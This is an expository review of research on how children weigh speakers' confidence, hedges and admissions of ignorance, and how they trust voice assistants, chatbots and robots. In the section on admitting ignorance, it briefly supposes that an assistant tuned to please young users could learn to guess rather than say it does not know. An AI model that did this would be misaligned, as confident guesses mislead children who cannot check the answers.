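For each block, the informant either knows how well it works or doesn't. Her report is correct 99% of the time if she knows and 50% of the time if she doesn't. An informant with self-knowledge says "I know" when she knows and "I'm guessing" when she doesn't, apart from rare slips. An informant without self-knowledge says one or the other at random. The listener hears the claims, sees the evidence and works backwards using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new information.

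A simplified case shows why a confident mistake is so damaging. The version of the model that best fitted the adults assumes that 80% of people have self-knowledge and that those people misstate their certainty 1% of the time. Suppose the listener is sure that the informant did not know the answer, and she said "I know". The probability that she has self-knowledge is then:

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.07

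It has fallen from 80% to 7%. If she had said "I'm guessing", it would have risen to 89% by the same calculation. A listener who reasons this way should give her next "I know" much less weight in the first case, even though she was equally wrong in both.

Removing one or both traits produces simpler model listeners that track only accuracy, only self-knowledge or neither. Gelpí and colleagues compared how well each version predicted people's choices, penalizing extra complexity. They reported the result as the natural logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model explains the data than another. A value of 1.15 counts as positive evidence and 5 as decisive.

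For adults in the first experiment, the full model outperformed every simpler one by at least 14.7. For the 4-year-olds, the best model tracked accuracy but not self-knowledge. That model was also the best for the 3-year-olds, but it was practically tied with one that tracked neither.

The evidence that 4-year-olds used only accuracy is fairly weak. Their accuracy-only model beat the full one by just 1.18, which means the data favour it by a factor of about three. Some of these children may have been using calibration a little.

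Gelpí and colleagues therefore gave 4-year-olds an easier comparison. Two women recommended the same wrong block, one claiming to know and the other guessing. The women then disagreed about two new blocks, and both sounded sure. Adults preferred the woman who had guessed, by odds of 2.35 to 1. The 49 four-year-olds split 55% to 45%, which is consistent with chance. This time the model that assumed children track neither trait fitted their choices best, but the models' predictions were so similar that this is only weak evidence.

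Gelpí and colleagues suggest that judging someone's calibration is hard for a 4-year-old because the child has to picture a person who thinks she knows something, while also realizing that her sense of knowing is unreliable. Children this age typically understand that other people can hold false beliefs, but judging calibration takes an extra step of reasoning.

### An adviser who is right half the time

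Few real sources are always right or always wrong. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021), in *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty*, studied children with one moderately reliable adviser. Of these experiments, this is perhaps the closest to using a fallible assistant alone. The adviser gave no confidence cues, so children could judge her only by her track record.

In the experiment, 102 children aged 4 to 9 looked 200 times for a gold coin hidden behind one of eight rocks. Before each choice, a pointing hand showed the rock suggested by a woman supposedly playing in another room. After the child chose, the computer revealed where the coin was. One rock hid it 70% of the time, so a child could do fairly well without advice. The woman was right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the group.

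| Adviser right | Children followed a person's advice | Children followed unexplained computer shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 86% |
| 50% | 65% | 52% |
| 10% | 21% | 19% |

Children used the good adviser's advice well and learned to discount the bad adviser's. They had more difficulty with the adviser who was right half the time. Always picking the best rock would have found the coin on 70% of rounds, compared with 50% for always following her advice. Yet half the children in this group behaved most like someone who simply follows advice, and on average they followed it no less as the rounds went by. Younger children gave the advice more weight than older children did.

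The last column comes from a second experiment with 89 children, in which a patch of pixels replaced the hand. The experimenter called the patches "funny shapes" from the computer and said she didn't know why they appeared. Children relied on the patches less than on the hand, but their response to a meaningless glitch is weak evidence of how they would respond to an assistant that talks. Whether children judge machines as they judge people is a separate question.

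In a third experiment, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning halfway through, from 90% to 10% or the reverse. Most of the 129 children changed their strategy to match, although the younger ones held on to their first impression somewhat longer.

These children found out immediately, 200 times, whether the advice was right, which a child using a chatbot almost never does. If 4- to 9-year-olds overuse a mediocre adviser even with that feedback, they are unlikely to work out an assistant's accuracy from the few mistakes they happen to discover. Well-placed hedges could be most useful with this kind of source, since they could separate the good half of the advice from the bad, but Plate and colleagues didn't test that.

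### Combining two opinions

Older children can use confidence for more than choosing whom to believe. In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025) let 92 children aged 5 to 10 choose an answer between two conflicting claims, an option that most selective trust experiments leave out. The children played detectives who had to identify a guilty monster from a line of four that differed in a feature such as their number of spots. Two witnesses each accused a monster, sounding either sure or unsure. When they disagreed, there was always one monster between the two they had accused.

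If the witnesses were equally confident, a detective might reasonably suspect the monster in the middle. Children aged 8 to 10 chose it 48% of the time and those aged 5 to 7 chose it 23% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. The researchers estimate that children begin to choose it more often than chance at about 8.4 years old.

When one witness was more confident, children of all ages favoured her suspect. The younger group chose that suspect 54% of the time and the older group 60%. So the older children compromised because the witnesses sounded equally sure, not just because they liked compromises.

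However, the experiment doesn't show that children weigh confidence in fine degrees. When confidence differed, the older children mostly adopted the surer witness's answer, and they chose the middle monster no more often than they would have by guessing. The averages for the equal-confidence trials combine pairs of sure witnesses with pairs of unsure ones, so they don't show whether children responded differently to the two kinds of pair.

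The witnesses also had no track records. Baer told Dolan (2025), in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, that children would need to adjust their trust in a person's confidence if that person had a history of overconfidence. An 8-year-old who can combine two people's opinions by how sure each person sounds may still be unable to do this.

### One assistant instead of two people

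In most of these experiments, a child who turns away from an overconfident woman can immediately get an answer from a second woman sitting beside her. A child alone with an AI assistant that hedges its answer has to find another answer elsewhere or do without.

Even a clear hedge is probably less effective when the listener has no other source. In Gelpí and colleagues' first experiment, 79% of adults chose the block that a lone informant recommended, even though she had said she was only guessing and they had no other information. The paper also cites Vanderbilt and colleagues (2014), who found that young children still accepted claims from inaccurate informants when they had no other source.

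A forced choice can also fail to show a child's good judgment, because a child who thinks "I'd better check" can't say so when the only options are a modi and a toma. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment by Orticio and colleagues (2024) in which 4- to 7-year-olds who had encountered errors they could detect checked new claims more thoroughly before accepting them. So young children can respond to a poor record by checking more, even if they don't consider whether the mistakes came with a warning.

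The evidence comes from children judging people rather than AI assistants, and the most direct test of whether they give a speaker credit for being unsure with good reason involved only 76 children. Still, children under about 8 are unlikely to give credit for this, so developers shouldn't expect well-timed hedges to earn an assistant a reputation for honesty at this age, or to reduce the loss of trust when a mistake comes to light. For these children, a hedge is useful only if it prompts them to check the answer it comes with. Older children may begin to give credit for justified doubt, as adults do, but these experiments don't establish at what age.

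## When hedging or saying "I don't know" costs trust and when it earns it

An assistant that isn't sure what animal is in a child's picture can say "It's a whale" anyway, hedge with "It might be a whale", say "I don't know", or explain that nobody could tell from such a blurry photo. Experiments with human speakers seem to conflict on which response is best. In some experiments, preschoolers learn less from people who hedge or admit ignorance, but in others they keep learning from an adult who admits ignorance and stop trusting one who makes confident mistakes. The experiments differ in who else the children could turn to and in whether the researchers measured trust in the current answer or in later ones, and these differences explain much of the conflict.

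### What a hedge costs at the time

Four-year-olds can learn a new word from hearing it once if the speaker sounds sure. If the speaker starts with "hmm, I'm not sure, I think this is called a...", the children remember the event but don't learn the word. Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh (2022) report this in *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know*, drawing on their own research, which included recordings of electrical activity in children's brains.

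Admitting ignorance can also lower children's trust. Sabbagh and Baldwin found in 2001 that preschoolers preferred to learn words from speakers who knew the words over speakers who seemed ignorant. In 2005, Koenig and Harris found that preschoolers mistrusted a speaker who admitted ignorance when an accurate one was also available. *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, by Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, examines voice assistants that say "I don't know" and cites several such results in which that answer made children distrustful.

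A child who doesn't learn a hedged word is responding sensibly, since the word may be wrong, but misses out if it was right. Suppose an assistant teaches a child 100 new words, 80 of them correct, and the child learns every plainly stated word and no hedged one. If the assistant never hedges, the child learns 80 correct words and 20 wrong ones. If it hedges on everything, the child learns nothing. If it hedges on 25 words, including 15 of the 20 mistakes, the child learns 70 correct words and only 5 wrong ones. Real children aren't this strict, but the example shows why hedging is worthwhile only if the hedged answers are usually wrong.

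*How Do Children (and Adults) Interpret Confidence Cues?* (Juteau, 2025) found that adults and children aged 7 to 10 avoided hesitancy more than they were drawn to confidence. An assistant may therefore gain little trust by saying "It's definitely a whale" instead of "It's a whale", and lose more by saying "I guess it's a whale".

A plain answer can mislead when the fact itself is uncertain. In another experiment that Kushnir and colleagues describe, 5-year-olds learned which objects turned on a music machine. Black objects always worked, yellow ones never did, red ones worked 66% of the time, and white ones 33%. One group heard that red objects make the machine go and white ones do not, and later had trouble telling the unreliable objects from the reliable ones. Another group heard a version that began "Maybe the red ones sometimes make it go", and they learned the difference.

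That sentence contains two kinds of uncertainty, though. "Maybe" expresses the speaker's doubt, while "sometimes" correctly describes the red objects. The children may have needed only "sometimes". An assistant can use a word like that with full confidence because it doesn't express doubt about the answer.

### Admitting ignorance or making a confident mistake

The best-known evidence in favour of saying "I don't know" comes from *What I don't know won't hurt you* (Kushnir and Koenig, 2017). One group of preschoolers watched an adult admit that she didn't know the names of common objects such as a ball, a book and a cup. Another group watched an adult who claimed to know the names but got them all wrong, calling the ball "a shoe", for example. The 4-year-olds who saw the first adult were willing to learn new things from her afterwards, including words. Those who saw the second adult lost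 trust in her so completely that they wouldn't let her tell them where a toy was, even though they knew she could help them find it.

Each group saw only one adult, whereas Koenig and Harris had let children choose between an ignorant speaker and an accurate one. Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019), in *Preschoolers' Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, tried an intermediate design. They showed 41 children, aged three and a half to almost five, videos of two women. One shook her head over a ball, a cup and a shoe and said she didn't know what each was called. The other looked up from her phone to exchange greetings, so the children learned nothing about what she knew. Both women then named some unfamiliar objects and demonstrated uses for others.

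The children accepted the ignorant woman's name for an object on 32% of trials, but accepted her explanation of what an object was for on 51%. They also preferred not to ask her for names, while their choice of whom to ask about uses was close to chance. They shared stickers about equally between the two women and showed no clear opinion about which one knew more. So her ignorance about names reduced the children's trust in her mainly when they wanted another name.

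The 32% is hard to interpret because the children could also say that they didn't know or invent a name themselves, and the researchers usually counted these responses as not choosing the ignorant woman. Children who rejected her name gave one of these responses about as often as they accepted the other woman's name, so they would have accepted the other woman's name only about a third of the time as well. Hearing someone admit ignorance may have made the children more willing to leave the question open or work it out for themselves, and a good hedge from an assistant should do the same.

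Preschoolers prefer somebody who knows to somebody who admits she doesn't. But they will still learn from her if no one better is available, and they trust her much more than someone who makes confident mistakes. Admitting ignorance therefore seems to reduce trust in one experiment and increase it in another, depending on the comparison.

These experiments are an imperfect guide for assistants. The children in Kushnir and Koenig's study already knew that a ball isn't a shoe, so they could recognize a wrong answer. When children don't notice an assistant's mistake, it doesn't reduce their trust, whereas an honest "I don't know" disappoints them every time. An assistant tuned to please young users could therefore easily learn to guess.

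The ignorant adults in Kushnir and Koenig's experiment didn't know what a ball or a cup was called, which is very odd for an adult. Children may be more forgiving when the question is hard. The experiment also didn't include an adult who made a hedged mistake, such as "I think it's a shoe, but I'm not sure". Its result supports saying "I don't know" over being confidently wrong, but it doesn't show that hedging a wrong guess helps a speaker keep children's trust.

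### Whether a hedge marks the answer or the speaker

In an experiment by Juteau and colleagues, one woman sounded sure and another unsure, and they switched partway through. The 4- and 5-year-olds followed whoever sounded sure at the time. But they might have remembered how each woman sounded earlier and been influenced more by how she sounded now.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment without current cues to confidence. Forty-one children aged 4 and 5 first watched one woman name pictures confidently and another name them hesitantly. The experimenter then read out, in a neutral voice, names that the two women had supposedly written down for unfamiliar objects. The children chose the previously confident woman's name on an average of 2.51 of 5 trials, about the 2.5 expected from guessing.

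The children also showed little sign of having formed a general opinion of either woman's knowledge. When asked who knew the names of a lot of bugs, 23 of 39 chose the confident woman, and when asked who knew about stars and planets, 22 of 39 did. Neither result is reliably more than half. More of them wanted to play with her (25 of 37), but the researchers asked six questions of this kind, which gives about a one in four chance that at least one result will look reliable by luck.

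The experiment tested only 41 children, so it could have missed a slight preference for the formerly confident woman. On average, children's true rate of siding with her could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 58% of trials. The 28 children who remembered which woman had been confident sided with her 56% of the time, which isn't reliably different from guessing either. Juteau and colleagues accept that some of her earlier confidence may have carried over, but conclude that its effect on learning is small compared with that of current confidence.

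The results for younger children are much less clear. The researchers gave the word-learning task to 67 children aged about two and a half to just over three. These children sided with the currently confident woman on 2.73 of 5 trials, not reliably more than chance, and did no better when neither woman changed her manner. They followed her on 69% of first trials but only around half of later ones, and many seemed to repeat whichever word they had heard last. In a simpler task, 72 children watched a man play with toys, and his current confidence had no reliable effect on whether they copied him. They copied him more if he had been hesitant earlier, which the researchers can't explain. Since these children barely responded to confidence, the experiment can't show whether they would have held earlier hesitation against someone.

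Juteau and colleagues' findings for 4- and 5-year-olds seem to conflict with the study by Varhol and colleagues, in which a woman's earlier ignorance about names did make children trust her later names less. But Juteau and colleagues gave children weaker evidence against the speaker. Their hesitant woman said "I guess that's a dress?" about a picture the children couldn't see, so she could have been right and the picture hard to make out. The woman in the other study couldn't name a ball in plain view. Children may need evidence this strong before they trust a speaker less on later questions. If so, an assistant can hedge on a difficult picture without much risk to its other answers, but repeatedly failing on easy questions could reduce children's trust in it on that subject.

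### Questions that nobody can answer

"I don't know" can mean that the speaker is ignorant, but it can also be the best answer anyone could give. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016) call the second case virtuous ignorance in *The Better Part of Not Knowing*. They asked when children recognize that a person who claims to know the number of leaves on all the world's trees is a worse expert than one who says it can't be known.

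*The better part of not knowing* (Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, 2015), an earlier conference paper on the same project, reports a study in which more than 100 children and 53 adults saw 16 questions, each with answers from two supposed experts. Half the questions had a knowable answer, such as the number of keys on a piano, and half did not. One expert always gave an exact number, and the other always said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants chose which expert they thought was better.

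Everyone did well on the knowable questions, choosing the exact answer about 90% of the time overall. Results on the unknowable questions differed by age. The table shows how often participants chose the expert who said the answer couldn't be known, where guessing would give 50%.

| Group | Average age | Chose "not possible to answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5.6 | 28% |
| First grade | 6.5 | 27% |
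| Second and third grade | 8.2 | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 10.5 | 74% |
| Adults | 38.6 | 90% |

The youngest children clearly preferred the expert who gave the impossible number, so they weren't just guessing. The 2016 paper adds an experiment with predictions about the future, which showed the same pattern. It puts the change at around age 9.

Kominsky and colleagues tested whether the younger children had simply not realized that nobody could count all those leaves. They asked another 55 children, aged 5 to 8, to rate how hard various things would be to find out by touching a line that ran from "easy" to "hard". The children then chose between experts on closely related questions. Even the 5- and 6-year-olds rated the unknowable items as harder, but they chose the expert who admitted ignorance only 24% of the time. The 7- and 8-year-olds chose that expert 43% of the time.

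The researchers conclude that young children know some things are hard to find out but can't yet use this knowledge to doubt a confident speaker, perhaps because they can't hold back their first impulse to believe her. That is plausible, but the children may have thought the unknowable items were hard rather than impossible to find out. The 5- and 6-year-olds rated these items only a little above the middle of the difficulty scale on average, while adults rated them much closer to the top. A child who thinks that counting the grass in New York would be quite difficult might well be impressed by an expert who had managed it. The researchers reply that a person's difficulty ratings didn't help predict their choices once they accounted for age. But the study included few children, and the ratings themselves changed with age, so this is suggestive at best.

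It is also unclear why the older children chose as they did. Birch and colleagues note that this forced choice, like the one in their own first experiment, can't show whether children are rejecting overconfidence or favouring justified doubt. A ten-year-old may think an exact count of the world's leaves is silly and choose the other expert by default. So it is safer to say that children aged about 9 and over reject absurd precision than that they admire an expert for admitting ignorance. The experiment also left out what may be the most useful answer, a rough estimate with an explanation of why nobody has an exact figure.

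Young children may prefer the exact number partly because it answers the question. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, children compared a speaker whose statements had to be true but told them nothing with one who gave information they couldn't check. They preferred to ask and believe the informative speaker, on some measures by age 4 and on all of them by age 5. Being right wasn't enough to earn their trust if they learned nothing from it, and a bare "I don't know" also teaches them nothing.

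The expert in Kominsky and colleagues' experiments gave a reason for saying "I don't know". The researchers expect that this mattered, since a person who knows nothing about leaves could say the same, but they didn't test a version without the reason. Still, an assistant that explains why a question has no exact answer gives older children something to judge it by. A six-year-old who hears the same explanation will probably believe a sibling who says "exactly nine million" instead.

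### Hesitation as careful thought

A quick, certain answer to a question about what is right or fair can make a person look careless. In *Sometimes Hesitancy is Key*, Severson, Birch and colleagues (2017) tested whether children see it this way. They asked 44 children aged 6 to 8 to rate a speaker who was either confident or hesitant and who answered either factual or moral questions. One factual question was which of several animals has no blubber, and one moral question was which of three hungry animals (a seal, a sea otter or a sea lion) should get the last piece of shrimp. The confident speaker said, "Definitely the otter." The hesitant speaker said "maybe" to each animal in turn before settling on the otter.

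On factual questions, the children rated the confident speaker as smarter and agreed with her more. On moral questions, they rated the hesitant speaker higher. *Context Matters in Children's Reasoning about Confident and Hesitant Individuals* describes a later stage of the project with 96 children aged 3 to 8. In the preliminary analysis, these children preferred confidence for facts but not for moral claims. This is a weaker result than the earlier preference for hesitancy on moral questions, perhaps because the group included much younger children.

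The full study has since appeared in the journal *Child Development*. In the University of Montana news release *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust*, Shimek reports that children become more discerning about confidence by about age 8. Severson says in the release that older children "interpret hesitancy as a sign of careful thought" when someone is deliberating about a moral dilemma.

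Li and Kushnir (2025) conclude, in the full title of *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White*, that children appreciate people who approach moral dilemmas with humility. They ran two studies with 204 children. In the first, some 5- to 8-year-olds heard about characters choosing between two kind actions, while others heard about characters choosing between a kind action and a selfish one. The comparison is useful because someone who hesitates over a selfish option may just seem reluctant to be kind, whereas in a real dilemma both options are good.

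It is unclear why the children liked the hesitant speaker in the shrimp story. She mentioned every animal before choosing, so she may have seemed fairer, not just more thoughtful. A speaker who said "um" and then "the otter" might not have done as well. So when a child asks an assistant whether to tell a teacher that a friend cheated, laying out the competing considerations may work better than merely sounding unsure. The same research found that children preferred confidence on factual questions, so their approval of a hesitant moral answer doesn't suggest they would approve of "It might be a whale".

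Researchers studying intellectual humility look at how children see a person's general attitude to their own knowledge. An intellectually humble person holds views but accepts that those views may be wrong, while a diffident person has little confidence in their own views. In 2017, Hagá and Olson asked children and adults about humble, diffident and arrogant people. A more recent paper, *Do children value intellectual humility over intellectual arrogance?*, compared only the humble and the arrogant, in two studies with 229 children aged 4 to 11. By about five and a half, children preferred the humble person, and the preference grew stronger with age. It appeared both when the humble person seemed to be right and when the children couldn't tell whether that person was right.

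This seems to favor an assistant that admits its limits, but 5- and 6-year-olds also chose the expert who gave an exact count of the world's leaves. One likely reason for the difference is that an arrogant person can seem unpleasant as well as sure, and children who dislike her may also rate her as less knowledgeable. The humility studies also asked children whether a person was likable, nice, knowledgeable or smart, not whose answer they would write down. A seven-year-old could easily find the assistant that says "I might be wrong" nicer and still copy the answer from the one that sounds certain.

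## Whether children judge machines as they judge people

Almost all of the experiments described so far used human speakers, usually two women on video. Some of their findings should carry over to an AI assistant. A six-year-old who knows that "might" is weaker than "is" presumably knows it no matter who is talking, because it is a fact about English. But children interpret a mistake or an "I don't know" according to what they think the speaker is, and they often expect more of a device than of a person.

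### Whom children ask

In an article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Girouard and Gelman write that by about age 7, children choose devices over peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future.

The preference may begin earlier. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 143 children aged 4 to 6 choose whether to ask a voice assistant they knew, such as Alexa or Siri, or "a child like you" about things like how fish breathe underwater. A second experiment, with 167 children, replaced the other child with a classroom teacher. In both experiments, the children preferred to ask the assistant. The preference over a teacher is more striking, because young children have good reason to doubt that another child knows the answer.

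In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 children aged 5 and 6 chose between an Amazon Echo speaker and a person as a source of information about obscure animals. The children more often wanted to ask the Echo, but they showed no clear preference for either answer when the two disagreed. With so few children, the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Still, the choice to ask the Echo may partly reflect how much fun it is to talk to a gadget, rather than trust in its answers.

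The topic also matters. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research abstract by Murugavel and Girouard, 125 children aged 7 to 14 preferred people to chatbots for health questions.

### A parent or ChatGPT

Most of this research compares a device with a stranger, a teacher or an imaginary child. Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden compared a device with the child's own mother or father, testing 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes their study in detail.

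Each child chatted with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes and was then given 21 questions. For each question, the child chose to ask either ChatGPT on an iPad or their parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room. Only the chosen source answered. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

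The researchers scored each set of seven from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). The shares in brackets are converted from these scores, assuming each choice counts for one point.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 (ChatGPT 66%) | +2.09 (ChatGPT 65%) |
| Understanding people | +2.74 (ChatGPT 70%) | +2.83 (ChatGPT 70%) |
| The child's own life | −2.60 (ChatGPT 31%) | −4.26 (ChatGPT 20%) |

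The researchers had expected children to prefer ChatGPT for facts and parents for personal questions. They made no prediction about questions on understanding people, which the children treated much like questions about the moon. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

Six-year-olds put 31% of questions such as what their first word was to ChatGPT, which couldn't have known the answers because it had been told only the child's name and interests. Novelty may be part of the reason, since the children had just spent five minutes playing with ChatGPT and had no similar warm-up with their parent. An assistant that gets a question like this should say plainly that it can't know the answer, because some six-year-olds evidently don't realize this.

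When asked whether ChatGPT could make mistakes, 82% of the children said yes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 said that their parent knew more than the AI. These beliefs are compatible, although Astor and colleagues call them a "developmental paradox", because a child can think that ChatGPT sometimes gets things wrong and that their parents do so more often. A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would therefore tell most eight-year-olds something they already believe.

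The study is limited because the researchers used one AI system in one Swedish university city and tested the two age groups at different times. They also measured only whom children asked, so the study doesn't show whether the children would have believed a wrong answer.

### Machines that make mistakes

Children lose trust in machines that make mistakes, as they do with people. In an experiment reported by The New Daily (2023), five-year-olds met a woman who misnamed familiar objects, for example by calling a car a book, and a robot that named them correctly. When the two then disagreed about unfamiliar objects, the children sided with the robot, though perhaps only because they no longer trusted the woman.

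Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, used a more informative design, with 111 children aged 3 to 6 and three pairings of a robot and a person. In one pairing both were reliable, and in each of the others only one was. According to Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children tended to favour the robot when both were reliable. They can't have done so to avoid an unreliable speaker, because that pairing didn't include one.

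Li and Yow, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, found what seems to be the opposite in children aged 3 to 5. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that the younger children were more willing to accept new information from a person than from a robot when both had been wrong before. The older children distrusted inaccurate people and robots alike.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because children preferred the robot in Stower and colleagues' study when both informants had done well, and the person in Li and Yow's when both had done badly. Young children might be keen on a robot that works, but less forgiving of a robot than of a person when it makes mistakes. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the robots and the tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

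### Errors, apologies and tricks

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tracked how trust changed during a game played by 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults. Each played with one partner, either a young woman called Anne or a small humanoid robot called Nao. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it. The partner suggested a name, the player chose one, and the game showed whether the choice was right.

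The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, the partner reacted in one of three ways, depending on the group. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added that they were very sorry, and some pointed a finger and said they had given the wrong name on purpose.

A player who copied the partner every time would get four of the eight right, and one who ignored the partner would average 2.7. The best strategy, copying until the first mistake and then picking one of the other two names, averages 5.5. Losing trust quickly therefore helped in this game, but it wouldn't help with an assistant that makes one mistake and is then right nine times out of ten.

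The older children trusted their partners less than the younger children or the adults did, and they became even more sceptical after the mistakes. Everyone lost trust fastest in a partner who misled them deliberately, but only children, especially the older ones, rejected that partner's help outright. Whether the partner was Anne or Nao mostly made little difference, except when the partner apologised. Older children kept trusting the robot for longer if it apologised, but an apology from Anne had no such effect.

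An apology after a mistake helps a child only if it also helps them judge the next answer. In this game the next answer was wrong too, so the older children who stuck with the robot that apologized did worse. This result doesn't show that assistants should apologize. An apology also differs from a hedge, which comes before the child has decided what to believe.

Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children become more demanding at about 6 or 7 because school now expects them to master reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer has worse consequences for them. That would explain why adults, for whom a wrong answer in a word game matters less, were more forgiving. By the same reasoning, a seven-year-old might be stricter with a homework helper than with a talking toy, though the game didn't test this.

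Differences in feedback probably explain why children showed this scepticism in the game even though seven-year-olds preferred devices to teachers. The game exposed every mistake within seconds, which everyday use of an assistant rarely does. Children can expect a lot of machines and judge them strictly, yet keep trusting a poor one because they never notice its mistakes.

### Explanations that go in a circle

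An answer that a child can't check may still show signs of poor quality, such as circularity, where an explanation only repeats the question. Haber and colleagues give the example of saying that lights come on because somebody turned on the switch and it gives us light. A better explanation mentions the circuit and the flow of electricity. In research with human speakers, children as young as 4 prefer noncircular explanations, and the quality of an explanation can affect whom they want to learn from afterwards.

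For half the children in Haber and colleagues' first experiment, the voice assistant always gave the proper explanation and another child gave the circular one. For the rest, the roles were reversed. On the first question, most children liked the assistant's explanation better, and whether it was proper or circular made no detectable difference.

One reason may be that the proper explanations were harder to follow, and a four-year-old may well prefer an explanation they can understand. The proper explanation about fish involved gills, dissolved oxygen and blood, while the circular one was only that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. The experimenter read out both explanations and showed a photograph of each source, so the children didn't hear Alexa's voice. This makes the result more striking in one way, since the name "Alexa" alone was enough to produce a preference.

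An assistant can also explain why it is unsure, for instance by mentioning that a photo is blurry. If children of this age don't think less of a device for giving an empty explanation, they may not think much better of it for giving a good one.

### Devices that don't know

Girouard-Hallam and colleagues point out that smart speakers sometimes say "I don't know" because they can't find a response, not because the answer is uncertain. For example, there is no uncertainty about whether unicorns exist, but a child who asks may hear the same "I don't know" whether the device misheard the question, its search failed, or its makers decided to leave such questions to parents.

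This makes "I don't know" a less reliable signal from a machine than from a person. A child who often hears it in response to easy questions may learn to take it as "try again". Girouard-Hallam and colleagues describe research in which young children got frustrated when smart speakers couldn't answer, and the children reworded their questions to get a response. Older children were more willing to change the subject or ask something else.

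Rewording a question to an old smart speaker usually did no harm, since it either helped the device understand or produced another refusal. With a chatbot, a child who keeps asking may eventually get a guess and accept it over the honest answer that came first. Having the assistant say why it can't answer could reduce this problem, since a child has reason to ask again after "I didn't hear you" but not after "nobody has counted them."

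### What children think a trustworthy chatbot sounds like

The chatbots children design can also show what they expect from machines. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 young people made 119 chatbots with a tool called LUMI. The participants wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set four sliders to low, medium or high (scored 1 to 3).

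With the confidence slider on low, the chatbot hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...". On medium, it suggested that the user might want to verify the answer, and on high, it simply asserted the answer. The transparency slider controlled how readily the chatbot explained its reasoning, sources and limits. Both sliders started at medium. The table gives the average final settings.

| Group | Young people | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
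|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school, ages 7–9 | 76 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school, ages 10–13 | 24 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, ages 14–18 | 15 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

High schoolers chose reliably lower confidence and higher transparency for their chatbots than either younger group. None of the 44 elementary chatbots was set to low confidence, so their average of 2.68 out of 3 means that 30 were set to high. The high schoolers' average confidence setting was still slightly above medium. They wanted a chatbot that sounded fairly sure and was open about its limits.

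These differences may not be due to age. The elementary children spent three weeks of summer school turning pictures of toys into talking characters, the middle schoolers attended a two-day camp at a university, and the high schoolers met online over six weeks. A child may turn up a toy's confidence because a bold dragon is more fun than a nervous one. The middle schoolers' 58 chatbots also reflect the tastes of only 24 people. Ozturk and colleagues treat the differences as hypotheses to test in controlled research.

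Middle schoolers built 34 hobby chatbots, designing five to give incorrect answers and another five to talk nonsense or go off topic. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do. Another student set confidence to the maximum on their chatbot that gave wrong answers, and to medium on their academic one so that it would accept corrections.

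This second student understood that a chatbot's tone can be separate from its accuracy. Joke chatbots like this one could have raised the middle schoolers' average, but they don't explain the gap with high schoolers. The gap was larger among academic chatbots alone, where middle schoolers averaged 2.69 and high schoolers 2.13, though the high school average comes from very few chatbots.

Students evidently meant different things by "trustworthy". A child who says that a chatbot is trustworthy because it does its job may not mean that its answers are true. The same ambiguity affects surveys that ask children whether they "trust AI".

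The workshops may also have taught students a misleading lesson. Without telling them, LUMI replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones whenever an automatic grader judged a chatbot's instructions vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions improved. One middle schooler added a rule telling the chatbot to always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". It may have helped partly because clearer rules switched off the planted errors. Students revised the rules more than any other setting, as one would expect if they noticed that revising them worked. In an ordinary chatbot, an instruction to be careful protects much less against wrong answers.

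### One way of judging informants or two

These findings could mean that children have a single theory of informants, learned mainly from people, and apply it to anything that talks. They could also mean that children treat talking machines as a separate kind of thing, partly like a person and partly like an object. Psychologists call this second view the new ontological category hypothesis.

*Theory of AI Mind* supports the first reading. It adapted the false-belief task, in which children must work out what a character believes when the character doesn't know something the children know. Adults understood that two conversational AI devices may share the same "beliefs" in a way that two people don't. Children aged 3 to 8 treated the two devices just like two people. A child who thinks this way might correct the smart speaker in the kitchen and expect the one in the bedroom to keep making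 the same mistake.

Children's use of accuracy also fits the first reading, since they trust both robots and people less after hearing them get familiar names wrong. But their preference for devices over parents and teachers seems to fit the second, as does a finding by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues about unanswerable questions. Children began to favour a smart speaker that said "I don't know" at roughly the same ages as they do human experts who say it. However, they accepted that answer from the speaker at a younger age for predictions than for impossible counts, and from people at a younger age for impossible counts, apparently because they expect a computer to be good at counting.

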